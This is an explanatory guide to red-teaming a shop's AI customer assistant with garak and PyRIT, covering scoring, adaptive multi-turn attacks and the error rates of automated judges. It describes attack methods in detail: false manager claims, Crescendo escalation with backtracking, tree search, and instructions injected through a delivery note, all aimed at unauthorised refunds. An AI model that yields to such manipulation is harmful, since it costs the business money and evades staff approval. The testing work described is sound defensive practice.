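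According to garak's *Calibration*, the developers look for recent models to use as references, ranging from about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 100 billion. They take no more than two from any provider and prefer models whose parameters are public, because those are easiest to test. An application with filters and its own instructions is a different kind of target from these models. If the shop's assistant scores better, its filters may have stopped the attacks, and the model behind them could still be vulnerable to them.

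garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), modelled on the US military's DEFCON alert levels. For Z-scores, the middle 10% of models count as average, the bottom 15% as terrible and the top 15% as great. The developers set the boundaries for pass rates from experience. Grades 1 and 2 cover pass rates below 40%, so an assistant that passes 88% of the time gets at least a 3. A shop might still find it unacceptable that 12% of attempts to obtain an improper refund appear to succeed. The grade cannot take this into account, because the boundaries are the same whether a hit is a rude word or a lost payment.

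### One number for the whole scan

Some managers will want a single score. garak can produce one, the Tier-Biased Score Aggregate, which gives more weight to the probes its developers consider most important. They sort the probes into four tiers:

- Tier 1 contains probes where either a low pass rate or a low Z-score may be a problem.
- Tier 2 contains probes where a low Z-score may be a problem.
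- Tier 3 contains probes that matter only for certain uses.
- Tier 9 contains probes that are duplicated, out of date, unstable or not adversarial.

For each pair of a probe and a detector, garak takes the lower of the pass-rate and Z-score grades, so a good Z-score cannot offset a bad pass rate. It then calculates the harmonic mean of these grades separately for Tier 1 and Tier 2, ignoring the other tiers. The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low grades pull it down sharply. The final score is a weighted average of the two means, with Tier 1 counting twice as much as Tier 2, rounded to one decimal place.

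Suppose a scan has four pairs in Tier 1, with grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1. Their ordinary average is 4, but their harmonic mean is 4 / 1.6, or 2.5. If two pairs in Tier 2 both have a grade of 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3, or 3.0. A target with a grade of 3 on every probe also gets 3.0, so this score can mean either a single severe weakness or mediocre results throughout.

A serious problem can also have no effect on the score. garak's notes on the tiers suggest that probes which hide instructions in text encodings generally belong in Tier 3, so the aggregate may not change even if the shop's assistant readily follows encoded instructions. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that "relying on a TBSA score instead of the run report is a security risk".

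They also advise against comparing aggregates from different versions of garak or from scans with different settings. A target's score will most likely get worse with newer versions of garak, even if the target stays the same. The tool prints a checksum, a short code calculated from the run, and scans with different checksums are not comparable. If the shop upgrades garak and repairs its assistant in the same week, the testers should also run the new garak on the old assistant, because otherwise they cannot tell which change moved the score.

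The FAQ also says "No", the results are not scientifically valid, because the scores have no normalised scale and comparisons between different probes aren't meaningful. This makes an aggregate that combines probes harder to justify. Z-scores help in part, since they express each result relative to the same group of models, but they measure only how unusual a result is. If the assistant passes 88% of the refund prompts and 80% of a set of profanity prompts, the shop still has to decide which problem is worse.

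### What a scan of the bare model misses

The scan described so far targets the shop's assistant. Scanning the model through its provider's API is easier, and many people will do that first. By default, garak gives a chat model a one-line placeholder as its system prompt. The testers can replace this with the shop's own system prompt to make the test more realistic. The scan still leaves out the orders, the filters and the refund tool, so 24 hits would be 24 outputs in which the model promised a refund it had no means of issuing.

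A scan of the complete assistant covers more, but the web connector still reads only the reply field. If the assistant writes that it cannot help but calls the refund tool anyway, the detector identifies a refusal and garak records a pass.

Rubinlake adds that garak has only a few tests for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and that abuse of business rules needs separate tests. For example, a detector that checks one reply at a time could easily pass both halves of a refund split across two replies.

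Testing attacks through the delivery note takes some extra programming, because garak's web connector puts each prompt straight into the request it sends. The testers can write a small connector that saves each prompt as a delivery note on a test order, opens a new chat, asks when the parcel will arrive and returns the assistant's answer to garak. The rest of the scan then works as before, and the shop gets an ASR for this route too.

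## How PyRIT runs adaptive attacks

A customer who is refused an $80 refund will probably argue. PyRIT can simulate that argument, but it needs a second language model to play the customer and a way to detect when the customer has succeeded.

Microsoft lists 1.2.1 as the current PyRIT release. The default settings below come from its June 2026 documentation, which predates version 1.0, so teams should check them against their installed version.

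### The parts of an attack

Every attack has an objective, a sentence that states what the attack should achieve. In the shop's test, the objective is to make the assistant grant an $80 refund without staff approval. The target is the test copy of the assistant, which PyRIT can reach over HTTP.

The attacking model writes the messages. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* calls it the "adversarial target", even though it isn't the model being attacked, because PyRIT connects to both models in the same way. Microsoft recommends using a model without content moderation for this role, since a moderated one may refuse to write attacks.

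A converter changes a message on its way to the target, for example by translating or encoding it, much as a buff does in garak. Testers can apply several converters in a row.

The attack strategy determines what PyRIT sends and when it stops. Older versions called it an orchestrator, and some guides still use the term. Some strategies send a single message and others send several over a conversation, but a conversation is not necessarily adaptive. For example, Multi-Prompt Sending sends a prewritten list of messages in order and continues to the end even if the attack succeeds early.

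The scorer checks whether the attack has met its objective. It may return yes or no, or a number that counts as a yes above some threshold. Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers* explains how to build a scorer out of smaller ones, requiring a yes from either all of them or a majority. The shop could require a yes from two scorers, one that checks whether the reply grants a refund and one that checks whether the amount is above $50.

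Scorers can also read the whole conversation instead of one reply. That could catch two $40 refunds granted in separate replies, which garak's detector would miss. But the conversation includes the attacking model's messages, so a scorer that searches for "refund approved" might match the customer's claim rather than the assistant's answer.

Finally, PyRIT's memory is a database that stores every message, score and result, either in a local SQLite file or in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

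### One conversation, turn by turn

PyRIT's general multi-turn strategy is called Red Teaming. Suppose the attacking model first claims that a manager has already agreed to the refund. The assistant replies that it sees no approval on the order. The scorer then returns "no", with the reason that the assistant has not granted anything.

The attacking model uses the reply and the scorer's feedback to write its next message. This message might be a complaint that the manager must have forgotten to record the approval. If the assistant grants the refund, the scorer returns yes and the conversation ends. Otherwise the loop continues up to a limit, which is 10 turns by default according to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack*. The shop's testers set it to eight.

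Attacking models can be clumsy. In one example in Microsoft's documentation, the attacking model disguised its first request so thoroughly that the target answered a different, harmless question. It then sent the request undisguised and was refused, using up its two turns. A failed run therefore shows only that this attacking model did not succeed within this limit, and a better model or a persistent customer still might.

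PyRIT reports each attack as a success, a failure or, if the tester has not set up a scorer, undetermined. It also calls a run "completed" if it finished without a technical error, which Microsoft warns does not necessarily mean the attack met its objective.

### Escalation and tree search

The Crescendo strategy opens with a harmless question, then goes slightly further with each message, building on the target's own answers. Microsoft says it exploits language models' tendencies to give extra weight to recent text, follow patterns, and rely on text they generated themselves. Against the shop, the attacking model might ask how refunds work, then when the shop makes exceptions, then whether a late parcel would qualify, and only then request a refund.

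If the target refuses, PyRIT backtracks to the point before the refused message and tries a different approach, up to 10 times by default. Without this step, the refusal would stay in the conversation, and a model that follows patterns would probably refuse again.

Backtracking requires a target whose conversation history PyRIT can edit. This usually works with a bare model, because the caller sends the whole history with each request and can leave part of it out. But the shop's server keeps the history itself, and a customer can't delete a refusal from it. If Crescendo succeeds against the bare model after six backtracks, it may have used an ability no customer has. Testers can approximate backtracking on the real application by opening a new session and repeating the earlier messages, as a customer could, but the assistant may answer them differently the second time.

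Tree of Attacks with Pruning tries several messages in parallel. The attacking model writes a few versions of the request, the scorer rates the replies, and PyRIT drops the weakest branches and develops the rest. PyRIT can also discard messages that drift off topic. If PyRIT keeps the best three branches and the attacking model writes two new messages for each, that makes six messages per round and 30 after five rounds. A simpler method, PAIR, refines several separate lines of attack without branching. By default, PyRIT gives it three lines of up to five attempts each.

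Escalation is the better choice if the assistant gives way because of what it has already said, and tree search is better if the outcome depends on the wording of the request. Tree search also needs a scorer that gives degrees of success, because a plain "no" for all six messages gives no reason to keep one branch over another. At the shop, each branch would also need its own test order, since a refund granted on one branch would change the order for the others.

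Microsoft says that attacks over several turns tend to draw out harmful behaviour more reliably than single messages. It gives no figures, and the comparison isn't quite fair because an eight-turn conversation gives the attacker eight chances. A fairer test would allow the same number of requests for the single-message attack.

### When the scorer is wrong

In a fixed garak probe, a wrong verdict distorts the results but doesn't change which prompts garak sends. PyRIT uses the verdict to choose the next step, so a wrong one also changes which messages the target receives.

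Suppose the assistant writes on turn three that it has passed the $80 refund request to a colleague for review. This is what it should do, but the scorer marks it as a refund and PyRIT stops. The shop now has a false hit and may have missed a real one, because the assistant might have granted the refund on turn five.

The opposite mistake, missing a success, misdirects the attack. Suppose the assistant grants the refund on turn four by saying that the money should arrive by Friday, and the scorer doesn't count this as a refund. The attacking model receives feedback that its approach failed, and abandons it even though it worked. In a tree search, the same mistake can prune the best branch. Crescendo also has a separate check for refusals, which can be wrong too. If that check classifies a question about the order number as a refusal, PyRIT backtracks unnecessarily.

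Microsoft's documentation contains a false success of this kind, apparently by accident. In its tree search example, the judge scored the reply 0.85, above the threshold of 0.7, so PyRIT reported that the attack had succeeded. Yet the judge's explanation was that the reply did not directly address the task. A threshold of 0.9 would have prevented the mistake, though it might also have rejected partial successes that a tester would want to read.

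The example of the Red Teaming strategy uses the model under attack as its own judge. That keeps the demonstration short, but the shop should use a separate model to judge, because its assistant is instructed to be helpful to customers, which could easily affect its verdicts.

Testers can prevent early stops by telling PyRIT to score only the last turn, but this misses a refund that the assistant grants on turn four and withdraws on turn seven. They can also correct the scorer afterwards and rescore the conversations in memory. This fixes the count, but conversations that stopped early will still lack their later turns. Checking the scorer on replies that people have already labelled is therefore worthwhile before a long run.

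### From a garak hit to a PyRIT attack

In triage, the shop's reader kept the garak hit in which the assistant accepted a customer's claim to be a manager. The prompt behind that hit combines the attacker's goal with a method for achieving it. PyRIT needs the two separately, because the attacking model must be able to change the method while the goal stays the same.

| From the garak scan | In PyRIT |
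|---|---|
| The behaviour that the probe tests for | The objective |
| The prompt that produced the hit | The seed, used as the first message |
| The buff that altered the prompt, if there was one | A converter |
| The detector's criterion, corrected after somebody has read the hits | The question put to the scorer |
| The settings of the web connector | The target |

If the garak detector counted refusals that mention the $80, a scorer using the uncorrected criterion would stop conversations at the first such refusal.

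PyRIT stores an objective and its optional prompts in what Microsoft calls a seed group. A group can also include an earlier conversation for the attack to continue. When attacking the bare model, the testers could insert the whole garak exchange, including the reply in which the assistant accepted the claim. This would show what happens after the assistant accepts the claim, but not how often the assistant accepts it.

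It would work less well on the application, because the shop's server keeps its own history. PyRIT would have to put the earlier exchange into the text of its first message, and the assistant would then treat its own supposed reply as customer input. The shop's testers instead open a new session each time and send the garak prompt as an ordinary first message.

Testers can find good seeds in their notes from manual exploration as well as in garak's hit log, which mostly contains attacks that already work in one message. A polite question about the shop's refund policy will never be a hit, because it asks for nothing improper, but it could be an excellent opening for Crescendo.

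### Nine successes in 30 conversations

The shop's testers run 30 conversations of at most eight turns each, and the scorer marks the objective as achieved in nine of them, so the ASR is 9/30, or 30%.

PyRIT's ASR of 30% isn't directly comparable with the 12% from the garak scan, because garak counted single outputs and PyRIT counted conversations with up to eight chances to succeed. The testers also chose the seed because it had already worked, and PyRIT's scorer used different criteria. With a limit of four turns, the same attack might have succeeded less often. "Nine of 30 conversations, with at most eight turns each" is therefore more useful than "30%", particularly if the report also names the attacking model and the judge.

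The price of this run can be estimated from its model calls, which total at most 690. Thirty conversations of up to eight turns make at most 240 turns, each of which needs a reply from the assistant and a verdict from the judge. The attacking model writes every message except the 30 opening ones, which come from garak, so it makes up to 210 calls. The 21 unsuccessful conversations used all eight turns, so the run took at least 177 turns, even if the other nine succeeded on the first turn. The garak scan needed 200 replies from the assistant, plus a classifier that usually costs far less to run than a language model.

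Long conversations also make each call more expensive, because the model processes the earlier turns again. On the eighth turn, it rereads seven exchanges before the new message. Over all eight turns, it rereads a total of 28 exchanges (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 7), while eight separate prompts would involve no rereading. Some providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the difference in cost.

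Adaptive attacks are also slower. In Microsoft's examples, a script of two fixed messages took 1.5 seconds, two turns of Red Teaming took 16 seconds, and two turns of Crescendo took 55 seconds. These times are only a rough guide because they come from single runs with different objectives, and some runs had much longer replies. PyRIT runs one attack at a time by default, but it can run several at once.

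This result is harder to reproduce than the garak scan's, which came from 40 fixed prompts. The attacking model's messages change from run to run, and the judge may also give different verdicts on similar replies.

Because the memory contains every message, the testers can turn a successful conversation into a script and send it again with Multi-Prompt Sending. This makes a good regression test, but the assistant's replies may change. If the assistant asks for an order number on turn two this time, the scripted third message may no longer make sense. The script can therefore fail after a repair even if the repair didn't work, so the testers should also run the adaptive attack again.

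A team therefore gets more from each dollar by scanning widely with fixed prompts and saving adaptive attacks for a few objectives. When it launched PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) similarly said that its red team used automation for routine tasks and to identify risky areas that needed more attention.

### PyRIT as a scanner

PyRIT can also do the wide scan. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* lists a family of ready-made tests named Garak, and PyRIT now includes its own version of PAIR. Microsoft acknowledged both garak and PAIR as earlier work when it announced PyRIT.

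These ready-made tests, called scenarios, package attack strategies, datasets and scorers together. Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* distinguishes the tester's choice of strategies, which determines how PyRIT attacks, from the choice of datasets, which determines what it tests for. Context-aware scanning in garak makes a similar distinction between technique and intent. Within a scenario, PyRIT runs each combination of a strategy and its objectives as a unit and then collects the results.

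One scenario, the RedTeamAgent, mixes simple encodings with Crescendo and Red Teaming. Microsoft's *Foundry Scenarios* sorts its attacks into easy, moderate and difficult levels. A team could run the easy level on every release and the difficult one before a major launch. Microsoft intends scenarios to run with almost no preparation, but the shop would still have to add its own objective and scorer, as with garak's catalogue.

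PyRIT has two command-line programs for this. `pyrit_scan` runs one scenario and exits, which suits automated checks before a release, and `pyrit_shell` stays open so a tester can run several scenarios and compare them. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Command-Line Frontends*, which covers an older version, `pyrit_scan` exits with code 0 for success and another number for an error. The code appears to show only whether the scan ran without errors, so a team that wants to block a release after a successful attack should check the results too.

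A strategy called Sequential Attack tries several techniques on one objective and by default stops as soon as one succeeds. This avoids unnecessary attempts when the goal is to learn whether anything works, but the results are poor for comparing techniques, because the later ones are tried only on objectives where the earlier ones failed.

CoPyRIT is PyRIT's graphical interface for people who test by hand. They can talk to the target in a browser, track their findings and share them with colleagues. They could also use it to examine one of the nine conversations without writing any Python.

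The shop's team chose to scan with garak and hold conversations with PyRIT, but each tool can do some of both. garak compares results with those of reference models and calculates hit@k, which helps track a large set of prompts over time. A team that already uses PyRIT might prefer to keep all its results in one database and avoid maintaining two connections to the same application. A team that uses both tools has to remember that a garak detector and a PyRIT scorer can produce different results for the same reply.

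*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that configuring red-teaming tools keeps testers from the actual probing. It proposes an agent that takes an objective written in plain language, builds the attack, runs it and reports the results. The agent uses Dreadnode's software, and the paper presents it as an improvement on tools such as PyRIT and garak, so the paper's comparison is not neutral.

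### An evaluation for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) examined how well PyRIT tests agents, which are systems that plan and act through tools. The evaluation is part of a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange. Its testers installed PyRIT in an isolated environment and connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. They considered attacks that claim new privileges for the attacker, plant false memories, change an agent's goal or misuse its tools.

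These targets are models, so any permissions or memories in the tests existed only in the text of the prompts.

PyRIT did well on the tasks Microsoft built it for. The alliance reports full support for sending prompts in bulk, holding adaptive conversations, converting messages, scoring replies and logging results. It puts PyRIT's coverage of this core work at more than 95%, its coverage of agent tests that rely on prompts and replies at 80%, and its coverage of tests that check what an agent actually does at 40%. These percentages look like expert ratings rather than measurements.

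PyRIT's main gap is that it does not natively observe tool calls. In a Cloud Security Alliance example close to the shop's problem, an agent calls a financial system and PyRIT records only what the agent writes about it. PyRIT also can't read an agent's internal state or coordinate attacks on several agents at once, and it has no built-in way to detect behaviour that changes gradually over a long task. In a separate article, the alliance says that testing the whole system requires more data from the agent's software, its tools or a simulation. A team can write a scorer that reads such data, but has to build the connection itself.

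The evaluation also contains two tables that resemble experimental results, but the numbers may well be illustrative, so they aren't reliable evidence of PyRIT's success rates. In one table, a model refuses 18 of 20 prompts that plant false memories, complies with one and gives one ambiguous reply. In the other, it refuses 19 of 20 prompts about misusing tools and gives one ambiguous reply. The tables appear under the heading "Analysis Scripts and Expected Output Format", and the plan then lists running the tests as a next step. The plan's scorer can return only "yes" or "no", so it is unclear where an ambiguous result would come from.

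Even if they are real, they provide no evidence about adaptive attacks, because the plan allows only one turn per prompt. With 20 prompts, the model would have to resist every one to meet the plan's goal of a success rate below 5%, because a single success is exactly 5%.

Some of the evaluation's other criticisms depend on the version of PyRIT. It describes the built-in connections as limited to Azure, OpenAI and general web endpoints, but Microsoft's current list also includes Anthropic, Google, Amazon and browser automation. Microsoft (2025) also announced a public preview of a commercial product, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT's attack strategies to test models and agents.

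The alliance's warning about expertise is less likely to go out of date. Testers have to try several attacking models and several judges, because their quality varies and some attacking models won't cooperate. The alliance considers PyRIT hard for beginners and expects a security professional to set the strategy and interpret the results. The shop's security professional now has nine conversations in which the assistant seems to grant an $80 refund, and still has to check whether the refund tool ran in any of them.

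## Errors in automated verdicts and how to correct for them

The shop now has 24 hits from garak and nine from PyRIT, all judged by software. A person could read all 200 replies from the garak scan in an afternoon, but garak's probes often produce tens of thousands of outputs, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*. With that many outputs, a team has to rely on the software's count, so it needs to know how far off that count may be.

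A false hit is a harmless reply that the software marks as a successful attack, and a miss is a successful attack that it leaves unmarked. False hits raise the ASR and misses lower it. They may cancel out, but nobody can tell from the ASR alone whether they do.

### Keywords, classifiers and judges

A keyword detector searches the reply for fixed text. According to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026), PyRIT's first scorers worked this way, checking whether a password appeared in the output or treating the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Searching for the password works well because a model that leaks a password usually writes it out. Searching for "Sorry" is much less reliable. If the shop's assistant writes "Sorry about the delay, your $80 is on its way", the detector records a refusal.

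*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples of detector errors. One detector counted a response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had said it was willing to write unethical content. Another searched for a label followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon.

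A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a reply that grants a refund even if nobody listed its wording beforehand. It can also learn the wrong pattern. Replies that grant refunds tend to mention an amount and a date, so a classifier might flag a sentence from the shop's help pages, such as "An approved refund of $80 usually arrives within three working days", although the assistant has granted nothing. A classifier trained only on English replies may also do badly when a customer writes in Spanish.

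A judge can handle most of these cases, but it makes other mistakes. Microsoft's testers noticed that their judges sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and passed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording. In an example from Brokman and colleagues, the target's response contained both a refusal and a full answer to the same question. The judge identified the harmful information in the answer, but marked the whole response safe because it included a refusal. A judge could make the same mistake if the shop's assistant wrote "Our policy doesn't allow this, but I've refunded the $80 as an exception".

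Some errors come from the criteria that testers give the automated judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criteria for a successful attack from the judge that applies them, and points out that testers want to draw conclusions about success as the criteria define it. The paper also shows that precise criteria can be useless. If a team defined undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a keyword detector would make no mistakes. The shop has to decide whether an offer of $80 in store credit counts as a successful attack before it can say whether the judge's verdict is right.

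### How often garak's detectors are wrong

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (Meta's tests for models that write code) in the second half of 2024. They labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and checked the tools' verdicts against those labels. In the worst case, garak's detectors misclassified 37% of the results. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied mainly on judges, were the most reliable. The team excluded responses with ambiguous outcomes, so error rates in ordinary use were probably higher.

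Those figures are now mostly of historical interest because all these tools have changed. A later study from the same company, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), is more useful. It tested garak 0.13.2, in which 82% of the built-in detectors used fixed rules such as keyword matching. The study kept the prompts and replies the same and changed only the method of assigning verdicts, so any difference in the ASR had to come from that method.

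The study ran 25 categories of attack against three models (Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and collected about 23,000 replies. It ran each scan three times at temperature 0, which makes a model's replies nearly repeatable, so many of the replies are probably close copies of one another. Both garak's default detectors and a judge model, Grok-4.1, gave a verdict on every reply. The judge had the same general instructions for every category.

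The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading.

Disagreement doesn't show which verdict is right. For the 22 categories, Erez and colleagues therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, produce reference labels. It worked through a short list of checks for each reply and did not see the earlier verdicts. The default detectors agreed with these labels 72% of the time, and the judge 89% of the time. The averages conceal large differences between categories:

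| Category | Default detectors | Grok-4.1 as judge | Majority vote of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claims the model should contradict) | 2.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malicious code) | 20.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Topic (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| TAP (prompts from tree search) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 94.0% |
| Leak Replay (repeating training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% | 64.0% |

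An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Reversing the default verdicts for Misleading would make 98% of them match the reference labels. The detector and the other models seem to label opposite things as success here, although Erez and colleagues describe disagreement above 50% as near-random. A team could find this kind of fault by reading ten replies.

The default detectors did better than the judge in the ANSI Escape, AV Spam Scanning, TAP and Leak Replay categories. The difference was only 0.3 percentage points in ANSI Escape. It was nine points in Leak Replay, possibly because an exact text match is a sensible way to check whether a model has repeated a known passage. Every method did badly in Topic. Erez and colleagues suggest that such results may mean the success criterion itself is ambiguous, in which case a better judge wouldn't help much.

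### How far to trust the reference labels

The 72% and 89% measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. The first author checked it by labelling 200 replies by hand, and its verdicts matched his on 93% of them. It counted ten attacks as successful that he considered failures, and missed four that he considered successes.

If that 93% holds for all the replies, 7% of the reference labels are wrong, so each accuracy figure could be off by up to seven points in either direction. Against human labels, the judge's accuracy would then be between 82% and 96%, and the default detectors' accuracy between 65% and 79%. These ranges don't overlap, so the judge's overall advantage probably isn't an artefact of using one language model to check another.

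The evidence for individual categories is much weaker, because the two hundred replies include only eight or nine per category and the mistakes were concentrated in a few categories. One person's labels also can't show how often two people would disagree, which matters most in categories such as Topic, where success is hard to define.

The study doesn't cover the current version of garak either. Version 0.15.0 added a new refusal detector, according to AppSec Santa, a site that lists security tools. The study also tested bare models, and none of its attack categories involved obtaining a refund. It suggests that a team's choice of detector may change its results a great deal, but the team shouldn't apply the 72% to its own scan.

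### Replacing detectors and combining judges

Judges cost more than keyword searches, but a team doesn't have to use them everywhere. Erez and colleagues replaced garak's detectors with a judge one at a time, starting where the judge improved accuracy most. Replacing the first few raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Replacing more raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and fell to 89.3% when the judge replaced the detectors in all 22 categories.

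The full replacement cost $5.25, on top of about $14 to $15 for the target's replies. Almost half of the judge's input came from one category, Latent Injection, which has very long prompts. These prices apply to Grok-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service, with a judge that returned a single token. Asking for a written reason would cost more but make errors much easier to trace. The $5.25 also excludes the cost of the reference labels, which the team needed to work out which detectors to replace first.

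A majority vote of several judges can be no more accurate than the best judge alone. Erez and colleagues combined Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, whose individual accuracies were about 89%, 85% and 82%. The vote was right 88% of the time, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' mistakes had been independent, so they must often have been wrong about the same replies.

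Voting can also overrule the most accurate judge. On Leak Replay, Grok-4.1 was right 79% of the time, but the other two judges, which were right 61% and 57% of the time, often outvoted it. On TAP, the vote helped because the other two were more accurate than Grok-4.1. A team without labelled replies can't know which situation it is in, and three judges that agree may all be making the same mistake.

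### Measuring a detector against human labels

To measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity, testers need replies from attacks they already know succeeded or failed. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks the detector flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks it leaves unflagged.

garak's developers publish both figures for the detectors they have evaluated, under the names `hit_recall` and `pass_recall`. They take their labels partly from people and partly from a group of language models. They rank the detectors by a different figure, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of hits that are real:

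F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

garak rates an F1 above 0.8 as excellent, above 0.6 as good and above 0.4 as moderate. With at least 50 labelled samples, it also calculates a confidence interval for the score. The developers warn that F1 may not mean much for detectors that search for a fixed marker. Such a detector always does what its author wrote, and a low score may just show that successful attacks also take forms the author didn't cover.

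F1 has another weakness, which affects every kind of detector: it depends on how many real successes the labelled set contains. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

| Share of replies that are real successes | Share of hits that are real | F1 | garak's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | Excellent |
| 8% | 61% | 0.73 | Good |
| 2% | 27% | 0.41 | Moderate |

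The detector is the same in each row. It produces more false hits in the lower rows because they contain more failed attacks that it can mistake for successes. Labelled sets often contain about as many successes as failures, while most attacks on a reasonably secure application fail. A detector with an excellent F1 on a labelled set can therefore still produce a hit log that is mostly false hits.

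Microsoft measures PyRIT's scorers against human labels. Members of its AI Red Team and outside specialists spent months writing and grading several hundred prompts and replies. Where several people graded the same reply, PyRIT takes the majority's answer as correct. PyRIT's *Scorer Metrics* lists the results without specificity, but the published percentages imply it. They fit a set of 191 successes and 204 failures:

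| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o checks for a refusal, and any other reply counts as a success | 96% | 72% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o checks whether a statement about success is true | 70% | 92% | 0.78 |
| The same type of scorer in another configuration | 55% | 92% | 0.67 |

The refusal scorer has the highest F1 on the list, but it wrongly flagged 58 of the 204 failures. Such errors are expected because its rule flags any reply that isn't a refusal, including confused or irrelevant ones. It could be a good choice if a person will read every hit, but it would be a poor choice for stopping a conversation automatically.

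The last two scorers have the same model and temperature in the listing, so the 15-point difference in sensitivity probably comes from their instructions. PyRIT stores a scorer's evaluation results under a code calculated from its instructions, model and settings. When PyRIT runs a ready-made scenario, it prints the stored accuracy next to the attack results if Microsoft has evaluated that configuration. The shop's scorer uses a new question about refunds, so it has no stored accuracy. The testers can run the same evaluation on a file of replies that they have labelled themselves.

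PyRIT also has scorers that rate the severity of a reply from 0 to 1, and their accuracy can depend on the subject. One type of scorer was off by 0.16 on average when it rated violence and by 0.34 when it rated exploits. A scorer can also be consistent without being accurate. Microsoft's Azure content filter gave each violent reply the same rating every time, but it was off by 0.24.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

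Suppose the shop's testers label 100 replies that grant the refund and 100 that don't. The detector flags 90 of the replies that grant it and wrongly flags 5 of the others, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. The testers can use these two figures to estimate the true rate of granted refunds from the 12% in the garak scan.

Hits come from two sources. Real successes make up an unknown share of the replies, the true rate, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining replies are failures, and it wrongly flags a share of those equal to 1 − specificity. So:

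observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the shop, it gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%.

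That means about 16.5 of the 200 replies are real successes. The detector finds about 15 of them and misses one or two. It also flags 5% of the other 183.5 replies, which adds about nine false hits, for a total of 24. So about 62% of the hits are real. The formula doesn't identify which ones, so somebody still has to read all 24.

If the specificity is 0.88, the detector would flag 12% of the replies even if every attack had failed, so the formula gives a true rate of zero. If the specificity is lower still, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so the testers would report zero and suspect that their specificity figure doesn't fit this scan. The formula also breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a detector flags successes and failures equally often and its verdicts contain no information.

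The specificity of 0.95 is an estimate from 100 labelled replies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.98. Across that interval, the corrected rate ranges from about 1% to 11%. Having only 200 replies in the scan adds further uncertainty.

Uncertainty in sensitivity matters much less here. The detector flagged 90 of 100 labelled successes, which gives an interval of about 83% to 94% and moves the corrected rate only between about 8% and 9%. More than nine-tenths of the replies are failures, so a small error in specificity affects far more replies than an equal error in sensitivity. Testers with limited time should therefore label more failures than successes, and failures are also easier to find. If they label 1,000 failures and the detector leaves 950 unflagged, the uncertainty in specificity moves the corrected rate only between about 6.6% and 9.5%.

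Under the same formula, the corrected rate can depend heavily on the scorer. Suppose a scan of single replies has a measured ASR of 30%. If PyRIT's refusal scorer produced that figure, the corrected rate is about 2%. With the better of the two true-or-false scorers, it is about 35%, because that scorer misses more successes than it wrongly counts. These corrections assume that each scorer has the same error rates on the new replies as on Microsoft's labelled set, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

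Erez and colleagues use a simpler method, adding and subtracting the judge's error rate to get a range of up to 33 percentage points on either side of the ASR. This requires only the judge's accuracy, but the range covers the extreme cases where all the mistakes are false hits or all are misses. Testers who have separate figures for the judge's sensitivity and specificity can tell whether the ASR is too high or too low.

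garak has neither figure for the shop's own detector, so the testers have to calculate the correction themselves. A corrected rate should always appear next to the observed one, with the number of labelled replies behind it. Otherwise a reader can't tell a careful estimate from a convenient one.

### Which replies to label

The correction works only if the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled replies as in the scan. If the testers label a hundred short, clear refusals, the specificity will look high. But if the scan is full of long replies that mention the $80, sympathise with the customer and explain the refund policy, the testers would subtract too few false hits.

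The safest source of replies for the labelled set is the scan itself. If the testers pick replies at random and label them without looking at the verdicts, the set will contain difficult cases in their natural proportion. They should keep the ambiguous replies and label them by the shop's written rule, because the detector has to classify such replies too.

A random sample of 100 replies from this scan would contain only about eight real successes, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The testers could collect more by temporarily removing the $50 limit from the assistant's instructions on the test copy and saving the replies in which it grants refunds. These replies may be more straightforward than those an attacker obtains by persuasion, so the estimate could be too high. The shop can probably accept that error, since sensitivity has little effect on the corrected rate.

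### Several verdicts for one result

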